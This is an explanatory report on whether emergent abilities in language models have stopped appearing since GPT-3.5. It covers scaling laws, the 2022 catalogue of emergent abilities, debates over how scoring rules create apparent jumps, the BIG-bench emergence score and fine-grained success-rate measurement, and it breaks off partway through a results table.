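# Whether emergent abilities have stopped appearing in language models since GPT-3.5, and how to judge the evidence

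## The claim and the background to it

An ability of a large language model is emergent if smaller models of the same kind lack it and nobody would have predicted it from their performance. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) popularized the idea and collected examples from the work of many research groups. Some observers have since concluded that no emergent abilities have appeared after GPT-3.5, a generation of models that OpenAI released in 2022, and that later models only do the same things better. Forecasters care whether this is true because, if new abilities still appear unpredictably, test results from today's models are a poor guide to what the next ones will do. Safety researchers also care, because a dangerous ability that appears without warning leaves little time to prepare safeguards.

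### Training, loss and scale

A language model is a program that predicts text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The model is a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that start out random. During pre-training, a computer goes through an enormous amount of text, compares the model's predictions with the words that follow, and adjusts the parameters to make the right word a little more probable. Nobody writes the rules for these predictions by hand, and developers find out what the finished model can do by trying it. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes this with a borrowed phrase, "discovered, not designed".

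Many tasks can be framed as predicting the next words of a text. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022) gives the example of translation. If a user types "The Swahili translation of 'artificial intelligence' is", a good prediction of the next words is a translation. The text a user supplies for the model to continue is called a prompt, and a prompt that includes a few worked examples of the task is called a few-shot prompt.

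The standard measure during pre-training is the loss, the average error of the model's next-token predictions. The error for each token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives an error of 0.69, one tenth gives 2.30, and one gives zero, so a lower loss means better predictions.

Scale means the size of the training effort. It can be measured by the number of parameters, the amount of text, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, has 175 billion parameters and took about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. These measures usually rise together, but not always. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's Gopher but used about as much compute.

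Loss falls with scale according to a power law. For compute *C*, the law is *L* = *a*·*C*^(−*b*), with *a* and *b* fitted to the data. Every tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the loss by the same factor, and the points lie on a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Researchers call such relations scaling laws, and they have checked the one for compute over a more than ten-million-fold range. Parameters, text and compute have to grow in step, because a shortage of one limits the gain from the others, and the loss cannot fall below a minimum set by the unpredictability of the text itself. Within those limits, a developer can estimate the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute before training it.

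Pre-training yields a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training is all the training that follows, including instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and reinforcement learning, in which they reward outputs that people or automatic checks rate highly. In the months after GPT-4 came out, the newsletter AI Snake Oil distinguished capability, which a chatbot acquires in pre-training, from behaviour, which later fine-tuning heavily affects. A model can have a capability and not show it in response to a particular prompt. That was a reasonable description of the chatbots of the time. Developers have since put far more effort into post-training, and researchers disagree about whether it adds abilities or brings out existing ones.

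Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, one of the best known, consists of 57 tests in subjects from history to law, with four options per question, so blind guessing yields 25%. For another, BIG-bench, 450 researchers assembled 204 tasks, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* A benchmark score is the share of a specific set of questions that a model gets right with a particular style of prompt, so it is only indirect evidence of how useful or dangerous the model would be outside the test.

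### The catalogue of 2022

Larger models did steadily better on most BIG-bench tasks, but on others performance stayed near zero across a wide range of sizes and then rose sharply. Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic had described this mixture in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022), a few months before Wei and colleagues published. They argued that large models combine a predictable loss with unpredictable specific abilities. The two are compatible because any single task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, and one part can change quickly while the whole changes smoothly. They compare this with the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than conditions on a given day.

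Their clearest example is addition of three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion-parameter version got 8%, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%. On MMLU, Gopher models below 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, barely better than guessing, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The MMLU result is harder to interpret because these models differ more than fortyfold in size, and scores could have risen steadily between them. The gain was more modest for Google models that write short programs. The share of generated programs that solved the problem rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

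Ganguli and colleagues add a second kind of surprise, unrelated to steep curves. A model accepts any text as input, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic. Jack Clark, one of the paper's authors, made a similar point about GPT-4 in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison posted in March 2023. He said that when the model was released, neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the extent of what it could do.

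Wei and colleagues used such observations to define emergent abilities and list examples. They call an ability emergent if it "is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". Performance stays near the level of random guessing until models reach some threshold of scale, then climbs well above that level. CSET points out that the one-line definition leaves out suddenness and unpredictability, which the paper plainly intends. Read literally, it would cover any skill that builds up gradually, such as those a professional basketball player has gained since the age of five. The definition worth debating also requires that extrapolation from smaller models would not have predicted the ability.

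The list contains tasks that a model can do from a few-shot prompt and techniques that help only large models. Chain-of-thought prompting, the best known of these techniques, has the model write out intermediate steps before its final answer. On school-level word problems, this gave worse results than a direct answer in small models and much better results in large ones. Five rows from the paper's list illustrate its range.

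| Ability | Model | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-digit addition, gain from training on written-out working | LaMDA (Google) | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| 3-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Mathematical word problems, gain from chain of thought | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| 4- to 5-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
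| Word in Context (does a word have the same meaning in two sentences?) | PaLM (Google) | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The thresholds differ by more than four orders of magnitude, so there was no single size at which models began to show emergent abilities. Each threshold marks the point where performance rises above chance, which can still be far below competence. For example, three-digit arithmetic is listed at 13 billion parameters, but GPT-3 at that size still got more than nine out of ten additions wrong.

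The scale at which an ability appears can differ between models. Wei and colleagues found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which GPT-3 and the 137-billion-parameter LaMDA did no better than chance, while a PaLM model with only 62 billion parameters and less training compute beat chance. They suspect that better data and some differences in design were responsible, but nobody had run the experiments to separate the causes. The threshold for instruction tuning varied too. In the first experiments, it made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse and began to help only at 68 billion, but another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

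The last row of the table is relevant to any claim that models have stopped acquiring abilities, because experts suspected a built-in limit that a later model overcame. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context when given one worked example. Its developers suggested that the model's design or its next-word training objective might be to blame, and proposed trying a model that reads text in both directions. About two years later, PaLM passed the test with the same basic design and roughly eight times the compute.

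Jason Wei, the paper's first author, later extended the list on his website. *137 emergent abilities of large language models* lists 67 tasks from BIG-bench, 51 from MMLU, seven from individual papers and twelve prompting or training techniques. The 51 MMLU entries are separate subjects in a single examination, among them marketing, virology and high-school geography, and most of them emerge at the same step, between the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Chinchilla. Counting MMLU as one ability would reduce the total to 87. Any statement about how many abilities have emerged, or how many have stopped emerging, depends on choices like this.

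Wei expected the list to grow. More scale, he wrote, would unlock more abilities.

### No new abilities since GPT-3.5

All of this evidence comes from before the period in dispute. In September 2022, Stanford HAI described the original survey as a collection of results from the two years since GPT-3. OpenAI launched ChatGPT, which ran on a GPT-3.5 model, in November 2022, and released GPT-4 in March 2023. Wei's longer list includes GPT-3, LaMDA, Gopher, Chinchilla, PaLM and a few others, all of GPT-3.5's generation or older. The catalogue is no evidence for or against the claim that emergence stopped with GPT-3.5, since a list compiled in 2022 could hardly include later models.

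Doubts about emergence followed GPT-4 quickly. Wei reports in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, a post written the year after the paper, that some people had begun to call emergence overstated. Much of that criticism was about whether the jumps had ever been real or came from how researchers scored the tests. This report examines a different claim, that new abilities did emerge on the way to GPT-3.5 but none have emerged since.

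No canonical statement of the claim seems to exist, but an online discussion from 2025 comes closest. In *A Bear Case*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong on 5 March, Ruthenis (2025) predicted that no known way of improving language models would lead to artificial general intelligence, and that further progress would bring "subtle quality-of-life improvements" and little else. The comments under the essay are blunter. One commenter recalled looking at GPT-3.5 in 2022 and being unable to imagine further progress that stopped short of superintelligence. Two and a half years later, the commenter had changed their mind, calling the improvements since then "window dressing" and seeing "no new fundamental capability advances". A later comment says that GPT-4 "ended up as a sharper-looking GPT-3.5", and that progress after it had sharpened the same shape without changing it.

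Both comments are almost certainly by Thane Ruthenis. When asked what would change their mind, the first commenter linked to a list that another participant then called "Thane's list". The second commenter describes the point about agency as "the core of my argument", and an earlier reply in the same thread, apparently by the same person, repeats the first comment's recollection of having dreaded GPT-4. Several other participants put the chance that the essay's broad picture was right at between 60% and 80%, but that picture is mostly about the future, and someone could agree with it without accepting the remark about GPT-3.5.

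Ruthenis was writing when GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 and Grok 3 were the newest models, and said that further advances might come as a surprise. The remark was also part of an argument about agency, the ability to stay on course through a long and complicated task. Ruthenis thought that if scale were going to produce agency, it would have appeared by GPT-4. Stated more generally, the claim is that no language model since GPT-3.5 has shown an ability that GPT-3.5 lacked and that GPT-3.5's performance gave no reason to expect.

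That is stricter than what Ruthenis wrote, and the difference affects the verdict. A "fundamental capability" is much broader than the abilities in Wei's catalogue, which include unscrambling the letters of a word. Ruthenis dismissed the excitement over GPT-4 as being about "marginally harder physics puzzles". But if GPT-3.5 had been guessing at those puzzles, GPT-4 solved most of them, and no trend in smaller models had pointed to that result, then solving them would have belonged in Wei's catalogue.

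## What would count as a new emergent ability

Whether solving those physics puzzles would count as emergence depends on which of four properties a judge looks for: earlier models lacked the ability, its onset was sharp (scores rose from chance to well above it over a small increase in scale), nobody predicted it, and the developers did not deliberately train the model for it. Researchers use "emergent" for different combinations of these properties, so two people can agree on every measurement and still disagree about whether an ability emerged.

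### Four properties under one word

The definition Wei and colleagues use covers the first three properties. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, single out sharpness and unpredictability. Other researchers call an ability emergent simply because nobody explicitly trained the model for it. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, found this usage in work on numerical understanding, analogies and legal reasoning. Still others use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for a property that the model learned from its pre-training data. Rogers and Luccioni (2023), who cite this usage in *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, remark that "learned" would do just as well.

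Abilities often have some of the properties and lack others. Wei and colleagues list LaMDA's eight-digit addition as emergent even though researchers had trained the models for it. With only a few examples in its prompt, GPT-3 beat systems built specially for TriviaQA, a general-knowledge quiz. That was new, but Wei and colleagues do not necessarily count it as emergent, because scores had risen smoothly and predictably with scale. ChatGPT's chess moves look plausible but are often illegal. Rogers and Luccioni think anyone should have expected this of a model trained on a web full of game transcripts, whether or not its developers had chess in mind.

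Sharpness and unpredictability can also occur separately. Water freezes abruptly but at a known temperature, while a gradual improvement can be surprising if it begins after a long stretch of flat scores.

"Not trained for" is the most ambiguous of the four, and Rogers and Luccioni distinguish two meanings. It could mean that the developers did not know the training data contained relevant material. In that case, they write, training a language model is "a very expensive method to discover what data exists on the Web". Or it could mean that the training data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. Outsiders cannot establish that for a commercial model whose data is secret. Even for open models, researchers had no method for tracing an output to all the relevant text, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no evidence that any ability was emergent in this sense.

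Requiring that nobody trained for an ability has a large effect on the verdict about later models. When a model does badly in some area, developers commonly collect, label or synthesize more data for that area. A judge who applies this requirement will therefore exclude successes wherever developers made a deliberate effort. This makes it easier to claim that emergence has stopped, for a reason that has little to do with what the models can do. It makes more sense to record whether developers trained for an ability and keep it on the list either way. The two necessary properties of an emergent ability are absence from earlier models and unpredictability. A sharp onset is evidence of unpredictability, though weak evidence on its own.

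### The older meaning

Some of the dispute is about whether these abilities should be called emergent at all. Krakauer and colleagues explain that in complexity science, a system has emergent properties when a new and much shorter description is enough to predict its behaviour. For example, an engineer can predict the flow of water from its pressure and total mass without following each molecule. Emergence in this sense does not have to be sudden, and a benchmark score cannot establish it, whether the score jumps or climbs gradually. To establish it, researchers have to look inside the network for a simpler mechanism that explains the ability.

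Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions, and they would normally expect an emergent system to meet at least some of them:

- adding more components produces a new internal organization;
- the system goes through a rapid change, such as a phase transition;
- the system uses compressed internal representations;
- it forms a new internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities;
- what it learns on one task helps with different ones.

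They also think emergence is especially hard to establish in anything people build. Quartz produces a voltage under pressure, though nobody designed or trained it to. A language model is trained to behave as it does, so an impressive result could come from that training without any deeper reorganization.

Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, draws on the same tradition but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. A network's ability to recognize cats is spread across its weights, not held in any single neuron or layer, and he considers that a good reason to call it emergent, even if someone trained the network to do it. CSET likewise notes that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this broad sense.

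Neither standard can settle the argument about GPT-3.5. Any new ability is emergent under Havlík's standard. Hardly anyone has shown that an ability meets the stricter standard of Krakauer and colleagues, so nobody can use it to say that emergence has stopped. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) adopt the stricter standard in their survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* and say that most of the 137 abilities in Wei's catalogue remain untested against it. The claim that progress stopped at GPT-3.5 is about what models can do, so the relevant definition is the one based on performance.

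### Four versions of the claim

"No new emergent abilities since GPT-3.5" can mean at least four things, and evidence against one may leave the others untouched.

| Version of the claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| There have been none at all | One ability that GPT-3.5 lacked even with good prompting, that a later model has, and that earlier results gave no reason to expect |
| There have been fewer per order of magnitude of compute | A count, made the same way before and after GPT-3.5, that finds at least as many per tenfold increase afterwards |
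| There have been fewer per year or per release | The same count, divided by years or by releases |
| There have been none that change what kind of thing models can do | An ability of a kind that sceptics had named beforehand as out of GPT-3.5's reach |

The first version is the boldest and the easiest to refute, since one good example is enough. Finding one is harder than it looks, because it has to be an ability that GPT-3.5 really lacked. CSET points out that tests can generally show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one, because a better prompt might still bring it out. The same problem faces anyone defending the claim, who has to argue that every later model lacks anything new, including abilities nobody has thought to test.

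The second and third versions can easily give different answers. Suppose ten abilities appear with every tenfold increase in compute. If developers go from taking two years over each increase to taking four, the rate falls from five abilities a year to two and a half, although nothing about the models has changed. A company that releases twice as many models over the same period will also halve the number of abilities per release.

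A large gain between well-known releases has little bearing on emergence, since it can be perfectly predictable. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found dramatic gains both from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and from GPT-4 to GPT-5. It used the benchmarks that were prominent in each period, and it says there is no single objective measure of long-term progress. Its comparison is good evidence that GPT-5 was more than a slight improvement, but it doesn't show whether any of the gains were unpredictable.

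The fourth version is closest to what Ruthenis meant. *A Bear Case* accepts that later models are useful for somewhat more tasks, but attributes this to their having memorized more templates. In March 2025, Ruthenis thought models were still as bad at agency as they had been in GPT-3.5's day, citing software agents that broke down once a codebase became complex and game-playing agents that got stuck in loops.

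This version is the hardest to test because someone first has to say what a new kind of ability would be, and the commenters under the essay disagreed about that. One critic said that the sceptic's list of observations that would change their mind amounted to waiting for language models to become artificial general intelligence. Another participant defended the list, arguing that the tests that models had not yet passed really were close to general intelligence. If that is the only evidence a sceptic will accept, then "no new kind of ability" means "not general intelligence yet", and someone who thinks abilities are still emerging all the time could agree with it. The remarks about agency are more useful because people can measure whether an agent can keep working on a large codebase without breaking down, and Ruthenis committed to an answer for GPT-3.5.

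### Baseline, scale and comparison

Judging a particular ability also requires deciding where the period after GPT-3.5 begins. The simplest choice is a date, counting an ability as new if it first appears in a model released after November 2022. The alternative is a level of training compute. OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training compute, but the highest threshold in Wei and colleagues' list, PaLM's 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, could be used instead.

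The date and compute baselines give different answers for small recent models, because better data or training methods can lower the scale at which an ability appears. Wei and colleagues mention a 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback, which human raters scored higher than much larger models. If a small model released in 2025 can do something GPT-3.5 could not, the ability is new by date but may not be new by compute. The date is the better baseline for testing the claim that emergent abilities have stopped appearing, because people who say that progress has stopped usually include progress from better methods. The compute level is more useful for the narrower question of whether scale still produces surprises.

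Wei and colleagues also list dozens of BIG-bench tasks that could serve as candidates, because even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance on them. Many involve abstract reasoning, such as chess or difficult mathematics. The list predates the debate about GPT-3.5, so nobody can have chosen the tasks to favour one side. However, the tasks have been public for years, and later models may have trained on them.

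Researchers also have to choose how to measure scale. Wei and colleagues mostly plot scores against training compute, and sometimes against the number of parameters or the model's average error on a fixed set of Wikipedia text. Compute and average error produce similar curves for the Gopher and Chinchilla models. Wei and colleagues warn that the curves may not stay similar, and that no single measure captures every aspect of scale.

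The problem has since become worse. Berti and colleagues describe reasoning models as models that are trained with reinforcement learning after pre-training and that search for an answer while responding to a question. If a developer trains a base model with reinforcement learning until it solves half of a set of problems it never solved before, both versions sit at the same point on a graph of pre-training compute, and the improvement is a vertical line. Adding the compute used for reinforcement learning would separate them. Inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer a question, needs its own axis because the user can change it after training is finished. An ability may appear suddenly on one of these axes and gradually on another, so anyone reporting a jump should say which axis they used.

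The last choice is which models to compare. The cleanest comparison is within a model ladder, where the models share their data and training methods and differ only in scale. Schaeffer and colleagues restrict their argument to this case, with one task and one model family. But ladders tend to contain few models. The GPT-3 family they could test had four, and the largest was 26 times the size of the next largest. Rogers and Luccioni argue that nobody can call a rise sharp from so few points, and that more sizes in between would probably show a smooth transition.

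Comparing different companies' releases provides many more data points, but it doesn't show what caused the differences between them. PaLM scored 95.7% on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and BERT, a Google model from 2018, scored 70.1%. PaLM has roughly 1,500 times as many parameters and trained on more than 200 times as much text. Rogers and Luccioni add that the test may have been in PaLM's training data.

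A very large comparison can also hide jumps. Berti and colleagues describe a study by Sun and Wang that used two snapshots of a public leaderboard, one with 1,186 models and one with 4,569. None of the twelve benchmarks showed a sharp transition. This is evidence against a universal threshold at which all models acquire an ability, but much weaker evidence against jumps within model families. If each family jumped at a different size, the average over hundreds of families would still rise gradually.

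### The BIG-bench emergence score

The developers of BIG-bench proposed a formula for picking out sudden rises automatically. Sort the models by scale and call their scores *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. The emergence score is

*E* = ± (max *y* − min *y*) / √median[(*yᵢ* − *yᵢ*₋₁)²]

The sign is positive if the best score comes from a larger model than the worst score, and negative if it comes from a smaller one. The numerator is the range of the scores. The denominator is the size of a typical change in score from one model to the next. A high value means the total rise is much larger than a typical change, which happens when most of the rise takes place at once.

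If five models score 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60, the steps between them are 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.58. The squared steps are 0, 0.0001, 0.0001 and 0.3364. Their median is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. Dividing the range of 0.60 by 0.01 gives 60. If the scores instead rise evenly from 0 to 0.60, every step is 0.15 and the result is 4.

| Scores of five models | Range | Typical step | Emergence score |
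|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0.01, 0.02, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 |
| 0, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 |
| 0, 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.001 | 600 |
| 0, 0, 0.001, 0.002, 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 50 |

The third row has almost the same jump as the first, but its emergence score is ten times as high, entirely because of tiny differences among models that all fail the task. In the fourth row, the best model gets only 5% right, but its emergence score is close to that of the model that gets 60%. If the first four models all scored exactly zero, the typical step would also be zero and the formula would have no finite value.

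The emergence score can also miss a jump. Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The last step is 70 points, but the typical step is 10, so the emergence score is only 8.5. They use this example to criticize a cut-off of 100, which they attribute to Schaeffer and colleagues. They suggest that values between 20 and 100 might also qualify, but their example falls below that range too. Any fixed cut-off is doubtful, because the emergence score of a perfectly even rise equals the number of steps, so a straight line through 21 models scores 20.

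The formula uses scale only to put the models in order, so a large step counts the same whether the next model is twice as big or 26 times as big. For these reasons, the emergence score is useful for finding curves worth a closer look, but it can't establish that an ability is emergent. Schaeffer and colleagues write that it "only suggests emergence". They also warn about the number of curves. BIG-bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 ways of scoring each and about ten model families, or some 88,000 combinations, so some curves will look like jumps by chance.

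### Questions to ask of a candidate

A curve that stands out, or an impressive demonstration by a new model, still has to get past four questions:

1. Does the jump remain under a different scoring rule, or with enough test questions to measure the weaker models properly?
2. Did the model see the task in its training data, or did a better prompt bring out something that earlier models could already do?
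3. Would the jump appear at the same place if the developers trained the model again with a different random seed?
4. Could someone with only the earlier models' results have predicted it?

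## Does the scoring rule create the jump?

GPT-3's jump from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition comes from a test that counts a sum as correct only if every digit is right. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that many reported jumps come from scoring rules like this one, which give no credit for almost correct answers. They think the models improve gradually and the scoring rule makes the improvement look sudden. The developers of BIG-bench and Wei and colleagues had already noticed that a model's loss on a task could improve while its accuracy stayed flat. Schaeffer and colleagues turned that observation into a formula for how sudden a rise should look, and tested it.

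### From a smooth loss to a sudden score

The derivation starts from the scaling law. For a family of models with *N* parameters,

loss = *k*·*N*^(−*b*)

where *k* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, the chance of getting a token right is *p* = *e*^(−loss). As the models grow, the loss falls towards zero and *p* rises smoothly towards 1.

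Now suppose the correct answer is *L* tokens long (*L* is a length here, not a loss). Under the scoring rule known as exact match, the model gets a point only if every token is right. If its errors on different tokens are independent, its chance of getting the point is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times:

exact match ≈ *p*^*L*

For an answer of five tokens, this gives the following scores.

| Chance of getting one token right (*p*) | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of a zero score on a 100-question test |
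|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.24% | 3.5 | 78% |
| 0.5 | 3.1% | 2.5 | 4% |
| 0.7 | 17% | 1.5 | under 0.1% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 0.5 | under 0.1% |

The average number of wrong tokens, *L*(1 − *p*), falls by exactly one from each row to the next. Exact match rises by 17 percentage points as *p* goes from 0.3 to 0.7, then by another 42 as *p* goes from 0.7 to 0.9. On a graph of exact match, the models seem unable to do the task until one suddenly can, while a graph of wrong tokens in the same answers shows steady improvement. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens are not really independent, so the formula for exact match is only an approximation.

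Answer length also affects where the jump appears. Combining the two formulas gives a score of *e*^(−*L*·loss), so doubling the length lowers the score as much as doubling the loss. If halving the loss takes ten times as many parameters, a model needs to be ten times as big to score as well on ten-token answers as on five-token ones. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) derives the same relation for answers with several fields that must all be right. The relation fits the 2022 catalogue, where GPT-3's threshold is much higher for four- to five-digit arithmetic than for three-digit arithmetic, partly because the answers are longer.

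Multiple-choice scoring can also produce a jump, even though each question has only one answer to get right. A model gets the point if it gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. With four options, it might give the correct one 24% and score zero, then improve very slightly and score one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as reporting only whether a continuous quantity has passed a threshold. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, compares it to an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump increases steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle goes from almost nothing to almost certain over a short period. The average score on a whole test jumps only if many of its questions pass their thresholds at about the same scale, and rises gradually if they pass at very different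 scales.

Small tests make a jump look even sharper. A model with a true accuracy of 0.24% has a 78% chance of getting nothing right on 100 questions, and a graph will then show it at zero, the same as a model with no ability. Even a model with a true accuracy of 3% will score zero about one time in twenty. Scoring each token separately helps because 100 five-token answers contain 500 tokens, and because the accuracy per token is much higher than the accuracy per answer, 30% instead of 0.24%.

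### Three tests of the argument

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt. Under exact match, accuracy on answers of four or five digits rose sharply with model size. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance (the fewest tokens to add, delete or replace to reach the correct answer), the improvement looked gradual. When they generated more test questions, even the smallest model did better than chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically with the length of the answer, as *p*^*L* implies.

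Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. This is a good reason not to use edit distance to judge how well a model adds, but it is a weaker objection to the explanation of the jump. That explanation only requires *p* to rise smoothly, and counting wrong digits is a fairly direct way to check whether it does.

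Their complaints about the statistics are more serious. The graphs with more test questions have a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. This doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues, because a large rise can still be predictable. But they give no error bounds or statistical test for their claim that the curves "qualitatively" match their formula. Their data also include too few models, with too wide a gap in size before the largest, to show that anyone could have predicted the last point accurately.

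The second test was a survey of BIG-bench. If jumps came from the models themselves, they should appear under any reasonable scoring rule. Of BIG-bench's 39 preferred rules, at most five gave any emergence scores high enough to suggest a jump. In Wei's hand-annotated list of abilities, jumps appeared under only four rules, and two, exact match and multiple-choice grading, accounted for more than 92% of the cases.

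The 92% doesn't by itself show that the scoring rules cause the jumps. If most BIG-bench tasks use those two rules, most jumps will appear under them whatever the cause. Schaeffer and colleagues partly answer this objection by pointing out that BIG-bench often scores the same task in several ways, and the other ways mostly show no jump. They also got better evidence by directly comparing scoring rules on the same tasks, using LaMDA because its outputs were public. When they replaced the usual grade with the Brier score, LaMDA's jumps on a few multiple-choice tasks disappeared.

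The Brier score measures how far a model's probabilities are from the truth. For each question, it adds up the squared differences between the probability the model gave each option and the ideal value, which is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. A lower score is better. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that this score can improve without the model learning anything about the questions. Suppose there are four options, each correct equally often. A model that always gives option A 100% gets an average Brier score of 1.5. One that gives every option 25% gets 0.75, an improvement that comes only from spreading its probability evenly.

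Du and colleagues therefore treat 0.75 as the score for guessing and ignore any improvement that does not reach it. They apply the same idea to LaMDA and find that only the largest model beat guessing, which would mean the jump was still there. This finding depends on their inference about how Schaeffer and colleagues normalized the scores, so the LaMDA result is best regarded as disputed.

For the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to create jumps in image-processing networks, where nobody had reported any. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. They then counted only the images whose error was below a cut-off they chose, and for some cut-offs the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear all at once. Networks that classified handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they had to get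 several characters in a row right to score a point.

These experiments show that a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, but not how often that happened in language models. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that some of the abilities people had called emergent appear to be mirages, and they say explicitly that large language models may have other emergent abilities that are real.

### Jumps that remain under continuous scores

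Wei replied that some jumps do not go away. When models transliterate ordinary text into the International Phonetic Alphabet, a set of symbols for sounds, their loss has a large kink that breaks the earlier trend. The loss doesn't use a threshold, so the scoring rule can't have caused the kink. He also gave examples in which performance gets worse over several model sizes before it rises sharply. Exact match can't explain these by itself either, because *p*^*L* always rises when *p* does.

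Some of the other evidence on Wei's side is weaker, because partial credit does not guarantee a smooth score. Wei shows jumps under several BIG-bench metrics that award partial credit, and Berti and colleagues cite a jump in French-to-English translation under BLEU, a common measure of translation quality. BLEU multiplies together the shares of one-, two-, three- and four-word sequences that match a reference translation, so a zero for any length makes the total zero. A perfect three-word translation can score zero because it contains no four-word sequence. In simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues, BLEU fell sharply when the error rate per token rose slightly.

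Du and colleagues provide the most thorough evidence for jumps under continuous scores. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, using 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens for each. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens and tested the copies on twelve datasets. They also trained 28 smaller models from scratch. On all twelve datasets, models with the same pre-training loss got about the same score, whatever their size.

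Scores improved from the start on eight of the datasets. On the other four, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. These four were MMLU, a Chinese examination called C-Eval, and English and Chinese versions of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Du and colleagues repeated the analysis on MMLU and C-Eval using the probability that the model gave to the correct option and using the Brier score, and the turning point remained with both. The multiple-choice format can't be the whole explanation, since scores on RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues suspect that the difficulty of the questions explains the difference.

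This is good evidence against the idea that a continuous score will always reveal steady progress in weak models, but it is not evidence of sudden mastery. Scores stayed flat for a long stretch, then climbed gradually as the loss fell past the turning point. Anyone extrapolating from the flat stretch would have missed the climb, so the result is relevant to unpredictability. But Du and colleagues applied continuous scores to only two of the four datasets, and neither was the mathematics test, where every answer has to match exactly. The value of 2.2 also depends on the training text and how it was divided into tokens, so it can't serve as a threshold for other companies' models. Du and colleagues add that further turning points at larger scales are not guaranteed.

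Berti and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Gu and colleagues mixed made-up biographies into a large collection of web pages and tested how much of the biographical information models had learned. They found a sharp transition as the models got bigger, and it remained when they measured the loss. Other researchers compared training runs that differed only in their random seed and found that sharp differences between the runs persisted under continuous scores. A later section examines that result. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of work on how models operate internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some but not all of the reported cases.

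### Measuring success rates near zero

Switching to a continuous score changes what is measured, so critics can reply that they cared about correct answers. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this objection by keeping the strict rule and measuring the success rate much more finely. Its method, PassUntil, repeatedly samples the model's answers to a question until the model has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice. If it takes *K* attempts to get *r* successes, the estimated success rate is *r*/*K*. Sampling stops after about 100,000 attempts if the question proves too hard.

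Hu and colleagues trained two series of models with between 30 million and 2.4 billion parameters. Small models that would have scored zero on an ordinary test succeeded about once in 100,000 attempts, and the rate increased steadily with size. They then used the smaller models, up to 1.5 billion parameters, to predict how well the largest would do. Their more detailed method fits a separate curve to each question.

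| Task | Actual success rate | Predicted success rate | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing short programs, first series | 5.990% | 5.987% | 0.05% |
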